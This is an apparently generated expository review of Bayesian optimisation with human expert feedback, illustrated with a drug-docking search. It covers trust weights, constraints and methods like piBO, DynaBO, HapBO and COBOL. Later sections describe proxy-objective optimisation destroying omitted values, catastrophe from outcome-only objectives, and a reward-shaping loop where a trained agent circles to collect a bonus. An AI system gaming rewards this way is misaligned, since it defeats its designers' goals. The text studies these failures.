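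The opposite error is also possible. A chemist may stick to a mistaken answer to avoid admitting the mistake, or may distrust the docking program. Docking scores only estimate binding, so a chemist who thinks the program overrates greasy molecules has reason to prefer B even after seeing the scores. This chemist wants only strong binding but thinks f measures it badly. More docking runs could not settle the dispute, but laboratory measurements of a few molecules from each region might.

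The program can avoid some of these problems by asking the chemist, before showing any scores, which molecule will dock better and which one the laboratory should pursue. A chemist who expects A to dock better but would pursue B has a reason other than docking. If the chemist expects B to dock better, the program can show the scores and ask again which one to pursue. Some chemists will be wrong about docking and also care about synthesis, so their preference for B should weaken but not disappear.

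### Weights, requirements and trade-offs

If the chemist's goal is real, the laboratory can add it to the objective with a weight, turn it into a requirement, or look for the best available trade-offs and choose among them later. The choice between a weight and a requirement matters even in very simple problems. Suppose the objective for a dial is f = −x², which is highest at 0, but the process is safe only if x is at least 1. The best safe setting is 1, with a loss of 1 on the objective. A program that handles safety with a weight λ instead maximises

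−x² + λ(x − 1)

The slope of this sum is −2x + λ, so the maximum is at x = λ/2.

| Weight λ | Setting x | Is x at least 1? | Loss on the objective (x²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | no | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | yes, exactly | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | yes, by 2 | 9 |

Only a weight of λ = 2 gives the right answer, because the objective falls at a rate of 2 per unit of x at the limit. A lower weight leaves the process unsafe, and a higher one worsens the objective for safety that nobody asked for. Finding the rate at the limit in advance would require knowing the objective there, which the search is meant to discover. Like the trust weight, λ depends on units. If the laboratory records the objective as −10x², the right weight becomes 20, while the requirement that x be at least 1 stays the same.

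Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this case for training neural networks. In one of their examples, the network may keep at most half of its connections, and getting close to that limit took seven full training runs with different weights. They also argue that weights hide decisions about safety. Relaxing a stated limit is visible, but lowering a weight can have the same effect while looking like software tuning.

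Ramirez and colleagues describe alternatives that adjust the weight during the search. In the dial example, the program could start with λ = 0 and add the shortfall, 1 − x, after each step. The weight would be 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the setting would be 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, approaching 1. They accept that a fixed weight can be appropriate for a soft preference, which a person would give up for enough of something else. They add that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a network that meets a requirement on its training data may not meet it on new data.

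A weighted sum can also miss good compromises completely. Suppose there is a third region, C, and the chemist rates ease of synthesis from 0 to 1. The last three columns show the sum of ease and the docking score under different weights.

| Region | Docking score | Ease | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
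| C | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

No weight puts C first, because it beats A only if the weight is above 0.5 and B only if the weight is below 0.3. But C is the best choice for a laboratory that needs an ease of at least 0.5, because it docks better than B. A weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge of a graph of docking score against ease. C lies inside that edge, below the straight line from A to B, which passes through a docking score of 0.8 at an ease of 0.5.

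Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a continuous setting. Restated as a maximisation, the objective is −cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, and sin(x) may not exceed a limit, say 0.5. The best permitted setting is π/6, or about 0.52. Subtracting c sin(x) from the objective does not lead to this setting for any fixed weight c. If c is below 1, the maximum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which gives the worst possible value of the objective.

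A, B and C form a *Pareto front*, the set of options that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo, Li and colleagues, 2024) searches for the whole front with a formula that can reach the dents. Apart from a small correction term, each option's score is the smallest of its weighted values. With weights of 0.4 on docking and 0.6 on ease, A scores 0, B 0.24 and C 0.3, so C comes first. Every option on the front comes first for some choice of weights, so the program draws new weights at random each turn to cover the whole front.

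In their method, a person compares the options separately on each goal. Where measurements exist, they can replace the comparisons. The docking program could supply the binding scores, and the chemist would judge only which molecule was easier to make. A mistaken belief about docking would influence the chemist's answers much less than if the chemist judged which molecule was better overall. The chemist would make the final choice from the front with the docking scores in view. The method performed best overall in six simulated problems, including designing walking patterns for an exoskeleton.

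The main drawback of mapping the whole Pareto front is the resources it requires. Khatamsaz and colleagues consider a weighted sum more practical in many real projects, because mapping the front often takes too many resources and many of its extreme options are of no interest. They propose a search over different weightings, guided by a person's choices between the resulting designs. However, they tested it only in a simulation, with fixed formulas in place of the person, so the test did not show how well the method works when an expert changes their mind.

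### Asking whether a result is acceptable

A requirement needs a threshold, which pairwise comparisons do not provide. A chemist who finds B easier to make than A may think the laboratory could make both, or neither. The program therefore has to include a separate question about whether each option is acceptable.

In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) let people tune robots by watching two trials and saying which went better. The user can also report either trial as a crash, which may be a physical failure or behaviour that the user strongly dislikes. For every crash, the program adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed trial loses to each successful one, so 12 successes and 3 crashes add 36 comparisons. The preference model then gives low scores to the crashed settings and others like them.

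Crash reports reduced the share of trials that crashed from 30% to 11% in simulations where about half of all settings were unacceptable and the program compared each new trial with the best one so far. The final results were also slightly better. When the program compared two new trials each time, the share fell only from 18% to 12%. On a real pendulum that had to swing itself upright, 4 of 20 trials failed when the program used crash reports, and 8 of 20 failed when it didn't. After the researchers added a weight to the pendulum, 6 and 8 failed, respectively. With 20 trials for each method, the pendulum results are weak evidence on their own.

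Users report a crash after seeing the trial, so their reports are based on an outcome, unlike the vetoes that some designers in the virtual-reality study wanted to use on untested designs. The disadvantage is that the search has to try unacceptable settings before it can learn to avoid them, and Menn and colleagues do not guarantee safety. In their pendulum test without the weight, four of the eight reported crashes were successful swings that the user considered too aggressive. If the program treats every reported crash as a firm limit, it will also treat some strong preferences as firm limits.

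The user reports crashes separately from preferences, but the program stores both in the same preference model. This works in the paper's tests because the person's preference is the whole objective. If a laboratory added the same model to a docking score with a trust weight, a high enough docking score could outweigh a crash report. *C-GLISp*, an earlier method that Menn and colleagues discuss, instead learns a separate function for whether a result is satisfactory. This lets the program exclude molecules that the laboratory probably can't make, however well they dock.

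### Objectives that leave something out

So far, the chemist could name the missing goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a machine optimises an objective that includes only some of the L attributes of the world that a person values. In their model, more of any attribute is always better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

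Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The first two attributes start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a total of 16. The system's stated objective is the sum of only the first two, so it raises them at the expense of the others. The total peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. If the system continues, the first two reach about 7.1 and the others fall to 0, so the total drops to 14.1. The stated objective rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

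They prove that if such a process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, for any level of value, the set of possible states that reach it must be *compact*, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or brings value below that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for instance, when each further unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses, provided that total value and total resource use are sums over the attributes and the resources needed for a further unit never approach zero.

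The loss from a docking search over a fixed library is limited, because the search can do no worse than the worst molecule in the library. The best-docking molecule may also happen to be easy to make. The model better fits a program that generates new molecules, which can keep giving up other properties for a slightly better score. The generator that Neeser and colleagues trained on docking alone drifted in this way.

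Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that improving the objective also improves the total value. This is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. The second is for the person to update the objective regularly, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. In the example, an extra unit of revenue initially takes fewer resources than an extra unit of diversity, so the designer is right to start with revenue and engagement. By the time all four attributes equal 5, this is no longer true, and the designer should stop.

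In this model, feedback can be correct even when it begins to conflict with the objective partway through a search. A chemist who asked for strong binding at first may reasonably favour easy synthesis once the molecules bind well enough. The same reasoning could explain why the alloy team gave up some strength for ductility.

However, the model doesn't show whether to trust a particular chemist, because it defines success by the person's own values and assumes that the person can judge the current state correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work. Their guarantee for regular updates also requires that the machine change the world slowly and waste nothing. If waste were allowed, the machine could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the person reacted, and the safest course would be to switch it off immediately.

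In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider it unclear whether the harmful scenarios in this kind of work are easy to avoid. They prove that under certain conditions, nearly any fixed objective that judges only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent pursuing it is capable enough. A safe objective would need more information about what the person wants than is practical to collect. When the program chooses the pairs to compare, each answer supplies at most one bit, so 30 comparisons supply at most 30 bits.

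Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount leads to good outcomes. These results concern AI systems far more powerful than a program that picks molecules from a list. The content example shows a milder form of the same effect, in which a system that stopped halfway would do better than one that fully optimised its objective.

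### Treating the stated objective as evidence

A program can also allow for the possibility that its objective is incomplete. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the stated objective as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume designers tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind. The objective is therefore good evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, but much weaker evidence in new ones.

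Suppose a laboratory chose docking score as its objective while working with a library in which every molecule was easy to make. Adding a weight of 1.4 on ease of synthesis would not have changed any ranking in that library, so the choice of objective is no evidence against such a weight. If the program now moves to a library that contains region A, it should consider the objective possible both with and without the weight. Region A is better than B by 0.4 without the weight, but B is better by 1 with it.

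Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handle this uncertainty by choosing the option with the best worst case. The result depends on what counts as zero. If the zero point for ease is the easy molecules of the old library, A is worth 1.0 without the extra weight and −0.4 with it, while B is worth 0.6 either way, so the program picks B. If the zero point is the hardest molecule, A is worth 1.0 either way, while B is worth 0.6 without the weight and 2.0 with it, so the program picks A. In their tests, the best zero point was the average of what the agent would have encountered in the original situation.

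"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer's objective covered dirt, grass and the target, but the test maps also contained lava. A robot that followed the objective literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when it had no sensor for lava. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as one of the three familiar types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the labels do not depend linearly on the raw sensor readings, which made it harder to infer what the designer might have meant.

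Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out most of the method's limitations. It can find the true objective only if that objective, or something close to it, is among the candidates, so it cannot recover a concern for synthesis if the program has no measure of synthesis. It also assumes that the designer's errors follow a simple pattern, and the researchers leave systematic mistakes to later work. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. An equally cautious docking search could avoid new kinds of molecule, which are often what the laboratory is looking for.

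They therefore expect that asking the designer further questions will be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same assumption about designers, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the system asks the user about the situations where it is most uncertain. In the docking example, the program would show the chemist molecules from A and B with their scores and ask which to pursue. About 20 such questions would again usually be enough to tell whether ease should have a weight of 1.4 or none.

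## Which methods limit the damage from misleading feedback?

When a chemist gives advice at the start of a search, the program usually can't check it, because it hasn't yet docked the molecules that would reveal a mistake. Several methods therefore use the advice but limit the harm it can do. Giroux and colleagues distinguish four ways to limit it: fading the advice on a schedule, letting measurements outweigh it, testing it, and capping its effect from the start. Some of these methods have a *no-harm guarantee*, a proof that bad advice cannot worsen the long-run rate at which the search converges.

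### Fading the advice on a schedule

To keep a bad belief from slowing πBO permanently, Hvarfner and colleagues make it fade. Their full method evaluates the option with the highest value of

α(x) π(x)^(β/n)

where α is the acquisition function, π is the person's belief, n is the number of the current evaluation, and β expresses the person's confidence in the belief. As n grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and π(x)^(β/n) approaches 1 for every option, so the belief gradually stops affecting the ranking.

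Suppose the chemist considers region A 100 times less likely than region B to contain the best molecule, but A's acquisition value is 5 times B's. At evaluation n, this belief lowers A's score relative to B's by a factor of 100^(β/n), and the search moves to A once that factor falls below 5. With β = 10, this happens at evaluation 29.

| Evaluation n | Exponent β/n | A's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
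| 5 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 29 | 0.34 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Before evaluation 10, the exponent is above 1, so the program acts on a stronger belief than the chemist stated.

In their experiments, Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of evaluations, so the delay grows with the budget. In this example, it takes up about 29% of the search, whether there are 50 evaluations or 500. The influence of a narrower belief lasts longer. With a bell curve centred at one end of the range and a standard deviation of a tenth of the range, the far end is still at a disadvantage by a factor of about 150 at the last evaluation. Expected improvement can overcome even that once the search has fully explored the favoured region.

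For expected improvement, Hvarfner and colleagues prove that the worst-case simple regret is at most (max π / min π)^(β/n) times that of a search without advice. This factor is the disadvantage in the table if A and B are the extremes of the chemist's belief. It approaches 1 as n grows, so a wrong belief does not change the long-run rate of convergence. They add that short-term performance depends on the choice of π and β.

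πBO was tested with a narrow belief centred in the worst region of each of three problems: Branin, a two-dimensional test function, and simulated versions of two tuning tasks, one with six settings and one with eight. After 100 evaluations, πBO had recovered to about the same regret as a standard search. The standard search also evaluated the peak of the wrong belief at the start, so it was not completely free of the bad advice.

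Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024), in *Looping in the Human*, fade a learned preference instead of a stated belief. Their method, CoExBO, offers the user a choice of candidates, explains why it selected them, and learns from the user's answers. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) uses the same fading rule and gives the formula. At step t, the program sets the variance of the preference to

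σ_π²(x) + c t² σ²(x)

where σ_π² is the preference model's own variance, σ² is the surrogate model's variance, and c sets the speed. The program therefore treats the person's opinion as less and less precise. If it averages the opinion with the surrogate's prediction, giving each a weight of one over its variance, the opinion's share is at most 1/(1 + ct²). With c = 0.01, that is 50% at step 10, 10% at step 30 and 1% at step 100.

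Adachi and colleagues state that CoExBO converges to ordinary Bayesian optimisation in the long run, even with extremely adversarial advice. In the fusion paper, "no-harm" has only this long-run meaning.

### Letting measurements outweigh the belief

A schedule weakens good advice as quickly as bad advice, because it ignores the results. BOPrO, the method in *Bayesian Optimization with a Prior for the Optimum*, gives the results a larger role. It builds its ranking from

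π(x) M(x)^(t/β)

where M(x) is the surrogate model's probability that x is among the best options, and t is the number of evaluations. Suppose the chemist's belief favours B by 9 to 1, but the model gives A three times B's probability. A overtakes B when 3^(t/β) exceeds 9, which happens at evaluation 21 if β is 10. If the model gives A only 1.5 times B's probability, this takes until evaluation 55. If the model also favours B, as it may when the search has never docked anything in A, the passage of time strengthens the preference for B.

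This formula ranks options in the same order as π(x)^(β/t) M(x), so BOPrO also has a schedule. Hvarfner and colleagues based πBO's schedule partly on it, and they note that BOPrO lacks πBO's convergence guarantee. BOPrO did recover from a misleading belief in a test, but that is weaker evidence than a proof that it must recover. Its developers created the misleading belief by drawing 10 million random points for each dimension of the problem and centring the belief on the worst point.

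ColaBO, from *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Hvarfner, Hutter and Nardi, 2024), builds the person's belief into the Gaussian process by giving more probability to functions that match it. Suppose functions that peak in B start out nine times as probable as functions that peak in A. If a new docking score is three times as probable under the functions that peak in A, the odds in favour of B fall from 9:1 to 3:1. A second such result makes the odds even, and a third makes a peak in A more probable.

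Results from B may be about equally probable under both sets of functions, and would then barely change the odds. The number of informative results therefore matters more than the total number of evaluations. ColaBO's developers compared it with πBO using beliefs placed as far as possible from the optimum. In *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025) summarise work on ColaBO, πBO and a related method as showing that misleading beliefs slow the search but do not make it fail. ColaBO needs much more computation than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. In tests by Giroux and colleagues, it took 104 seconds to choose each evaluation, compared with 0.2 seconds, though the difference would hardly matter for an experiment that takes a week.

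Another way to get informative results is to reserve some evaluations for regions the expert didn't name. HypBO divides its search between the regions an expert names and the whole search space. If a chemist names B, the program can still sample A, although it may need many evaluations to find A if that region is small.

### Testing the advice before using it

Fehring and colleagues test a belief before it affects the search. Their method, DynaBO, lets a user add beliefs at any time and multiplies the acquisition function by

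Σ π_m(x)^(β/(t − t_m))

where the user supplied belief m at time t_m. Each belief fades according to its own age. Before accepting one, the program draws options from the region it favours and other options from around the best result so far. Restated as a maximisation, it accepts the belief if

average score of the suggested options − average score of the options near the best result ≥ τ

The score is usually the upper confidence bound. Fehring and colleagues set the threshold τ to −0.15, so the suggested region can score slightly below the current best and still pass.

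Suppose the search has found A, where the surrogate model predicts 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The upper confidence bound, which is the prediction plus two standard deviations, is then 1.1. If the search has also explored B and the bound there is 0.7, the difference is −0.4 and the program rejects a person's belief that B is good. If the search has not explored B and the model predicts 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the bound for B is also 1.1. The program then accepts the belief, which is reasonable because B might be good.

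The test is less useful when the search has only visited B. A belief in B then favours the same region as the best result so far, so the difference is close to zero and the belief passes. The test therefore can't reject advice to stay in a mediocre region, although it can reject advice to move to one that looks bad.

In tests that tuned machine-learning models, Fehring and colleagues repeatedly gave the program beliefs that favoured poor regions, which made both πBO and DynaBO perform worse. Rejecting suspicious beliefs helped significantly on every task except the tuning of one language model, where the program often failed to reject the bad beliefs. On two other tasks, the program rejected helpful beliefs and fell behind πBO until the user supplied a second belief. A higher τ would reject more beliefs, both bad and good. Like the trust weight, τ depends on the units of the objective.

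Recovery also depended on the surrogate model. In searches of 500 evaluations with Gaussian processes as the surrogate, both πBO and DynaBO recovered from the bad beliefs. With random forests, DynaBO needed the rejection step to recover.

Fehring and colleagues prove that DynaBO's simple regret approaches that of an ordinary search, even if the user's beliefs are misleading. The proof relies on each belief's influence fading and assumes that the user supplies a finite number of beliefs. If a chemist restated the same preference for B every ten evaluations, the fading would start again each time, and with β = 10 the exponent on the newest belief would never fall below 1. Only the rejection test could then protect the search, and the researchers suggest using it as a warning that the user can overrule.

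BOAP, the method in *Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties* (2024), tests the expert's preferences by choosing between two arms, one that uses them and one that ignores them. The program can return to the arm that ignores them, so it does not need a final judgment on whether the expert is right.

*Successive halving* tunes models by starting many settings on a small budget, dropping the worst half, giving the rest more resources, and repeating. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (Hennig, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) adds a user's belief to this procedure. Giroux and colleagues report that the paper proves a similar no-harm guarantee for this version.

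### Capping the effect of the advice

HapBO, the method of Giroux and colleagues, does not fade the belief or test it. Instead, it limits the belief's effect throughout the search. A language model translates an expert's description into a structured specification, and a fixed procedure turns this into a belief π(x) between 0 and 1. The search then multiplies the acquisition function by

(1 − w) + w π(x)

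where w is a level of trust between 0.1 and 0.9. The multiplier can't fall below 0.1 or rise above 1, so no region loses more than a factor of 10.

In the earlier example, an untried molecule had an expected improvement of 0.076 in A and 0.020 in B, and the chemist's belief was 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. With w = 0.9, the multipliers are 0.19 and 0.91. The search leaves B once the standard deviation there falls below about 0.04, compared with 0.02 under simple multiplication. Even if the chemist's belief for A is zero, the search visits A once the standard deviation in B falls below about 0.02.

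In the proof by Giroux and colleagues for expected improvement, the constant factor that a wrong belief adds to the regret bound is

1 / (1 − w(1 − π(x*)))

where x* is the best option. The factor is 10 if w is 0.9 and the belief gives x* zero, but only 2 if w is 0.5. The program calculates w from the confidence that the language model states and from the sources of the beliefs, with more trust in an expert's statements than in the language model's own. It does this before the search starts, so w stays the same even if the results contradict the advice.

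To see how the quality of advice affects the search, the researchers altered the formulas of four test functions with 6 to 15 dimensions. They gave the language model an altered formula as the expert's belief, then ran the search on the true function. The altered and true functions had a correlation of about 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. HapBO had the lowest average regret in all three conditions. Its advantage over searches without advice shrank as the correlation fell, but remained at 0.1. Even the worst beliefs came from the same family as the true function and had a slightly positive correlation with it, so they were inaccurate rather than opposed to the objective.

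A harsher test used 40 tasks from HPOBench, a collection of machine-learning tuning problems. The researchers centred the belief on the worst known setting for each task and gave every method the same deliberately misleading description. HapBO fell behind at first but recovered better than every other method that used the advice except BORA. By the end, HapBO's results were approaching those of random search, the strongest method without advice.

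The researchers also tested the same belief in different parts of the search. With good beliefs, HapBO and πBO finished about equally well, but HapBO did better with misleading and intermediate ones. It also did better than a search that used the belief as the surrogate model's prior mean. With helpful beliefs on the 40 tasks, HapBO's average final regret was 0.0026, compared with 0.0092 for the same search without a belief. Most of the difference came from random forests, one of the five kinds of model in the collection. For logistic regression, the search without a belief did slightly better.

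### Checking each suggestion

*Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) presents COBOL, a method for deciding separately for each evaluation whether to follow the expert. The expert accepts a proposed option if it seems worth evaluating and rejects it otherwise. The program learns a rejection score g(x) from these answers. The expert rejects x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g(x))), so a score of zero means that acceptance and rejection are equally likely. The program keeps a range of scores that fit the answers so far.

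Restated as a maximisation, each round goes as follows.

1. The program finds its own candidate, which is the option with the highest upper confidence bound U(x).
2. It finds an expert-guided candidate, which is the option with the highest value of U(x) − λg(x). For g(x), it uses the lowest rejection score in the plausible range. The weight λ sets how strongly the expert's opinion counts.
3. It checks two conditions. Under the *score condition*, the expert-guided candidate's upper confidence bound must be at least as high as the best lower confidence bound of any option. Under the *uncertainty condition*, the standard deviation at the program's own candidate must be at most η times that at the expert-guided candidate.
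4. If both conditions hold, it considers the expert-guided candidate. When it is unsure how the expert would judge this option, it asks. If the expert rejects the option, the program records the answer and starts a new round without an evaluation. Otherwise, it evaluates the option.
5. If either condition fails, it evaluates its own candidate without asking the expert.

The program increases λ when the lowest plausible score for the expert-guided candidate is above zero and decreases it when that lowest score is below zero. An expert who objects to the program's suggestions can therefore gain influence over the next ones. Xu and colleagues point out that their proof of the method's safety relies on the two conditions, not on λ, and would hold even if the program chose the expert-guided candidate by the expert's opinion alone.

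Suppose the search has evaluated several molecules in B but none in A, and the chemist accepts only molecules from B. With a multiple of two and η = 3, the default in the experiments, the two candidates might look like this.

| Candidate | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own, in A | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Expert-guided, in B | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

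The score condition holds, because 0.7 is above the best lower bound of 0.5. The uncertainty condition fails, because 0.3 is more than three times 0.05, so the program evaluates A and measures 1.0. If the standard deviation in A then falls to 0.05, A's lower bound rises to 0.9. B then fails the score condition, because its upper bound is 0.7, so the program no longer follows the chemist to B, whatever the value of λ.

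The proof follows the same reasoning. If the confidence bounds are correct, the best possible score is no higher than the upper bound of the program's own candidate. The score condition ensures that the expert-guided candidate's upper bound is at least as high as the lower bound of the program's candidate. Evaluating the expert-guided candidate therefore loses at most the sum of the two intervals' widths. The uncertainty condition keeps this loss within a fixed multiple of the interval width at the expert-guided candidate. That width shrinks as the search evaluates the region, so the search can't keep losing 0.4 in B after it has learned B's value.

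Xu and colleagues show that cumulative regret over T evaluations is of order Γ(T)√T, where Γ(T) is the maximum information gain. The bounds for corrupted measurements include a term for the amount of corruption, but this one has no term for the expert. The docking scores stay accurate even when the advice is bad, so the program can always check the advice against reliable data. Following the expert multiplies the original method's bound by a constant factor of (2 + η)/4, which is 1.25 for η = 3. A larger η gives good advice more influence but increases the possible harm from bad advice.

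They also prove that the program queries the expert less and less often, which they call a handover guarantee. With a linear model, the number of queries over T rounds is of order (log T)³, or about 330 for 1,000 rounds if we ignore constants. With the smoother model used in the experiments and four dimensions, the order is (log T)^15, or about four trillion for the same 1,000 rounds. The bound is therefore too loose to show that queries become rare in a search of realistic length, and the best evidence that they do comes from experiments.

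One experiment used the four-dimensional Ackley function and a simulated expert whose accuracy the researchers could vary from −2 to 2. At an accuracy of 1, the expert accepted the best option about 95% of the time. At 0, it answered at random, and at −1 it rejected the best option about 95% of the time. Each of the ten repeats started with three measurements and ten expert answers, followed by 40 evaluations.

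Answers with positive accuracy made the search faster. With random or adversarial answers, it converged about as fast as ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The questions also became less frequent within the 200 rounds shown. Results mostly varied less with η, between 1 and 5, than they did between runs. These adversarial experts ranked the options in exactly the reverse order of the objective, so their favoured options scored very low. An expert who favours a second-best region like B is harder to overrule, because the program has to distinguish 0.6 from 1.0.

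Xu and colleagues then worked with four experts on lithium-ion batteries, all with postdoctoral-level knowledge, on four problems of designing an *electrolyte*, the substance that carries charge inside a battery. Two problems used familiar materials, and two used new ones (a polymer nanocomposite and an ionic liquid). Each expert labelled 50 random options before seeing any results. The researchers trained a model on these labels to answer the program's questions in the experts' place, so the experts could not change their minds during the search. The experts also chose options themselves, without the program's help.

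With the familiar materials, COBOL outperformed all the other methods. With the new ones, the experts' choices were worse than random. Two methods that rely more on the expert, including CoExBO, had difficulty converging, while COBOL gradually matched the search without advice. The experts misled the search unintentionally. Their experience with familiar electrolytes apparently did not carry over to the new materials, which nobody could have predicted from their qualifications.

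COBOL assumes that an expert's opinion stays the same during the search. The researchers tried making the program forget old answers, in case the expert had learned something since, but initial trials showed no significant improvement.

### What a no-harm guarantee leaves open

CoExBO also has a no-harm guarantee, but this did not help it enough on the unfamiliar batteries. That result is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to an unlimited search, whereas the experiment ended after 40 evaluations. In the πBO example, the search makes 28 evaluations before it goes to A, and these add 11.2 to cumulative regret if they are all in B. The same guarantee would hold if the delay were 28,000 evaluations, since the effect of any finite delay disappears in the limit.

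Constant factors can also be large in practice. For smooth functions of m variables, the standard bound on simple regret with expected improvement falls roughly as n^(−1/m), where n is the number of evaluations. In four dimensions, making up for a factor of 10 in the bound would take 10,000 times as many evaluations. The loss in a real search is usually far smaller, as HapBO's recovery on the 40 tasks suggests. But these proofs limit only the worst case and do not rule out the losses on small budgets that Giroux and colleagues concede.

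All of these proofs also depend on a suitable surrogate model. Xu and colleagues assume that the objective belongs to a known family of functions and that the confidence bounds are wide enough to contain it. In the earlier example of bad starting points, five similar results from B led the program to underestimate the uncertainty about A. COBOL's own candidate would then probably be in B as well. A search without advice would make the same mistake with this model, so a guarantee of doing no worse than that search is of little use here.

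The advice may even have caused the poor model, as the chemist's starting points did in that example. Some of the proofs avoid this problem by fixing the model's settings in advance, which many real searches don't do.

A method that guarantees full protection against bad advice does not necessarily guarantee faster progress with good advice, and Xu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to guarantee both. A method can guarantee faster progress only if it assumes that the advice points in the right direction. The researchers describe a modified version of COBOL that guarantees improvement, but only if the expert is helpful.

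Fehring and colleagues claim to prove that DynaBO is robust and makes faster progress. In their theorem on faster progress, a belief confines most of the search to a small region, and cumulative regret grows more slowly because there is less to learn there. They write that the theorem holds whether or not this region contains the best option. If the region is B, however, cumulative regret grows by 0.4 per evaluation, so it eventually exceeds any bound that grows only as √T, up to slowly growing factors. The theorem supports faster progress when the belief is right, and recovery from a wrong belief depends on the belief's influence fading.

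### When the advice is a real constraint

The methods in this section define harm as a loss on the measured objective. If the chemist prefers B because the laboratory can't safely make the molecules in A, the program gradually overrules that preference as it would a mistake. With πBO, it proposes a molecule from A at evaluation 29. With HapBO, it proposes one once A's acquisition value is more than ten times B's, even if the chemist gave A a belief of zero.

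COBOL gives limited protection because the chemist can reject only expert-guided candidates. When either condition fails, the program evaluates its own candidate without asking, which is how it reached A in the example. It also stops asking once its prediction of the chemist's answer is certain enough, so it may evaluate an expert-guided candidate even when the predicted answer is a rejection. Xu and colleagues say explicitly that they don't treat the expert's belief as a constraint on the search, since experts can be wrong. If a laboratory let the chemist veto any candidate, the proof would no longer apply, and a mistaken veto could again keep the search out of the best region.

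A laboratory can avoid this problem by setting a firm limit as a requirement, or including a softer goal in the objective, before the search starts. The guarantee then applies to the best permitted molecule or to the combined score. But if the laboratory mistakes one of the chemist's guesses about docking for a requirement, none of these methods will correct that mistake.

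## What happens when the conflicting signal is a reward used in training?

A reward that conflicts with the task can train a system to avoid the task, and the system keeps avoiding it after the feedback stops. To change this, its developers have to retrain it or return to an earlier version. By contrast, a laboratory that hasn't used a chemist's feedback in training can stop following it and dock a molecule from region A the next day.

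*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. At each step, the system takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Training makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to a high total reward. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, so the search is over behaviours instead of molecules. Later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount factor* δ of 0.95, a reward one step later is multiplied by 0.95, and a reward two steps later by about 0.90.

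Many tasks give a reward only at the end, which makes them hard to learn. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a common remedy, *reward shaping*, which adds a second reward to guide the system during the task. When a person supplies this reward, it resembles the preference that Kristiadi and colleagues add to the objective, except that the system can collect the reward repeatedly.

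### A small bonus that outweighs the goal

Suppose a system can reach its goal in three steps. The goal pays 10 on the third step and ends the episode. A trainer also pays a bonus b for the first step of another route, which looks promising but leads back to the start after three steps. The system can collect this bonus on steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, for as long as it likes. From the start, the two behaviours are worth

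goal: 10 × 0.95² ≈ 9.0

loop: b(1 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁶ + …) = b / (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 7.0b

The loop is worth more than the goal once b exceeds about 1.29, so a bonus of about an eighth of the goal's reward is enough to make the system avoid the goal. Each lap returns the system to the same choice, so it does better to keep looping than to head for the goal after a few laps. The more weight the system gives to the future, the smaller the bonus has to be. The threshold is about 2.20 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.29 with a factor of 0.99.

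More training does not correct this. A system that has learned the exact value of both behaviours will still choose the loop, just as a search with a perfect model of f still goes to region B when the added preference is large enough. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm found such a loop when they trained a simulated cyclist to ride towards a goal. They added a reward that seemed reasonable, and the cyclist rode in circles to keep collecting it.

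### Added rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

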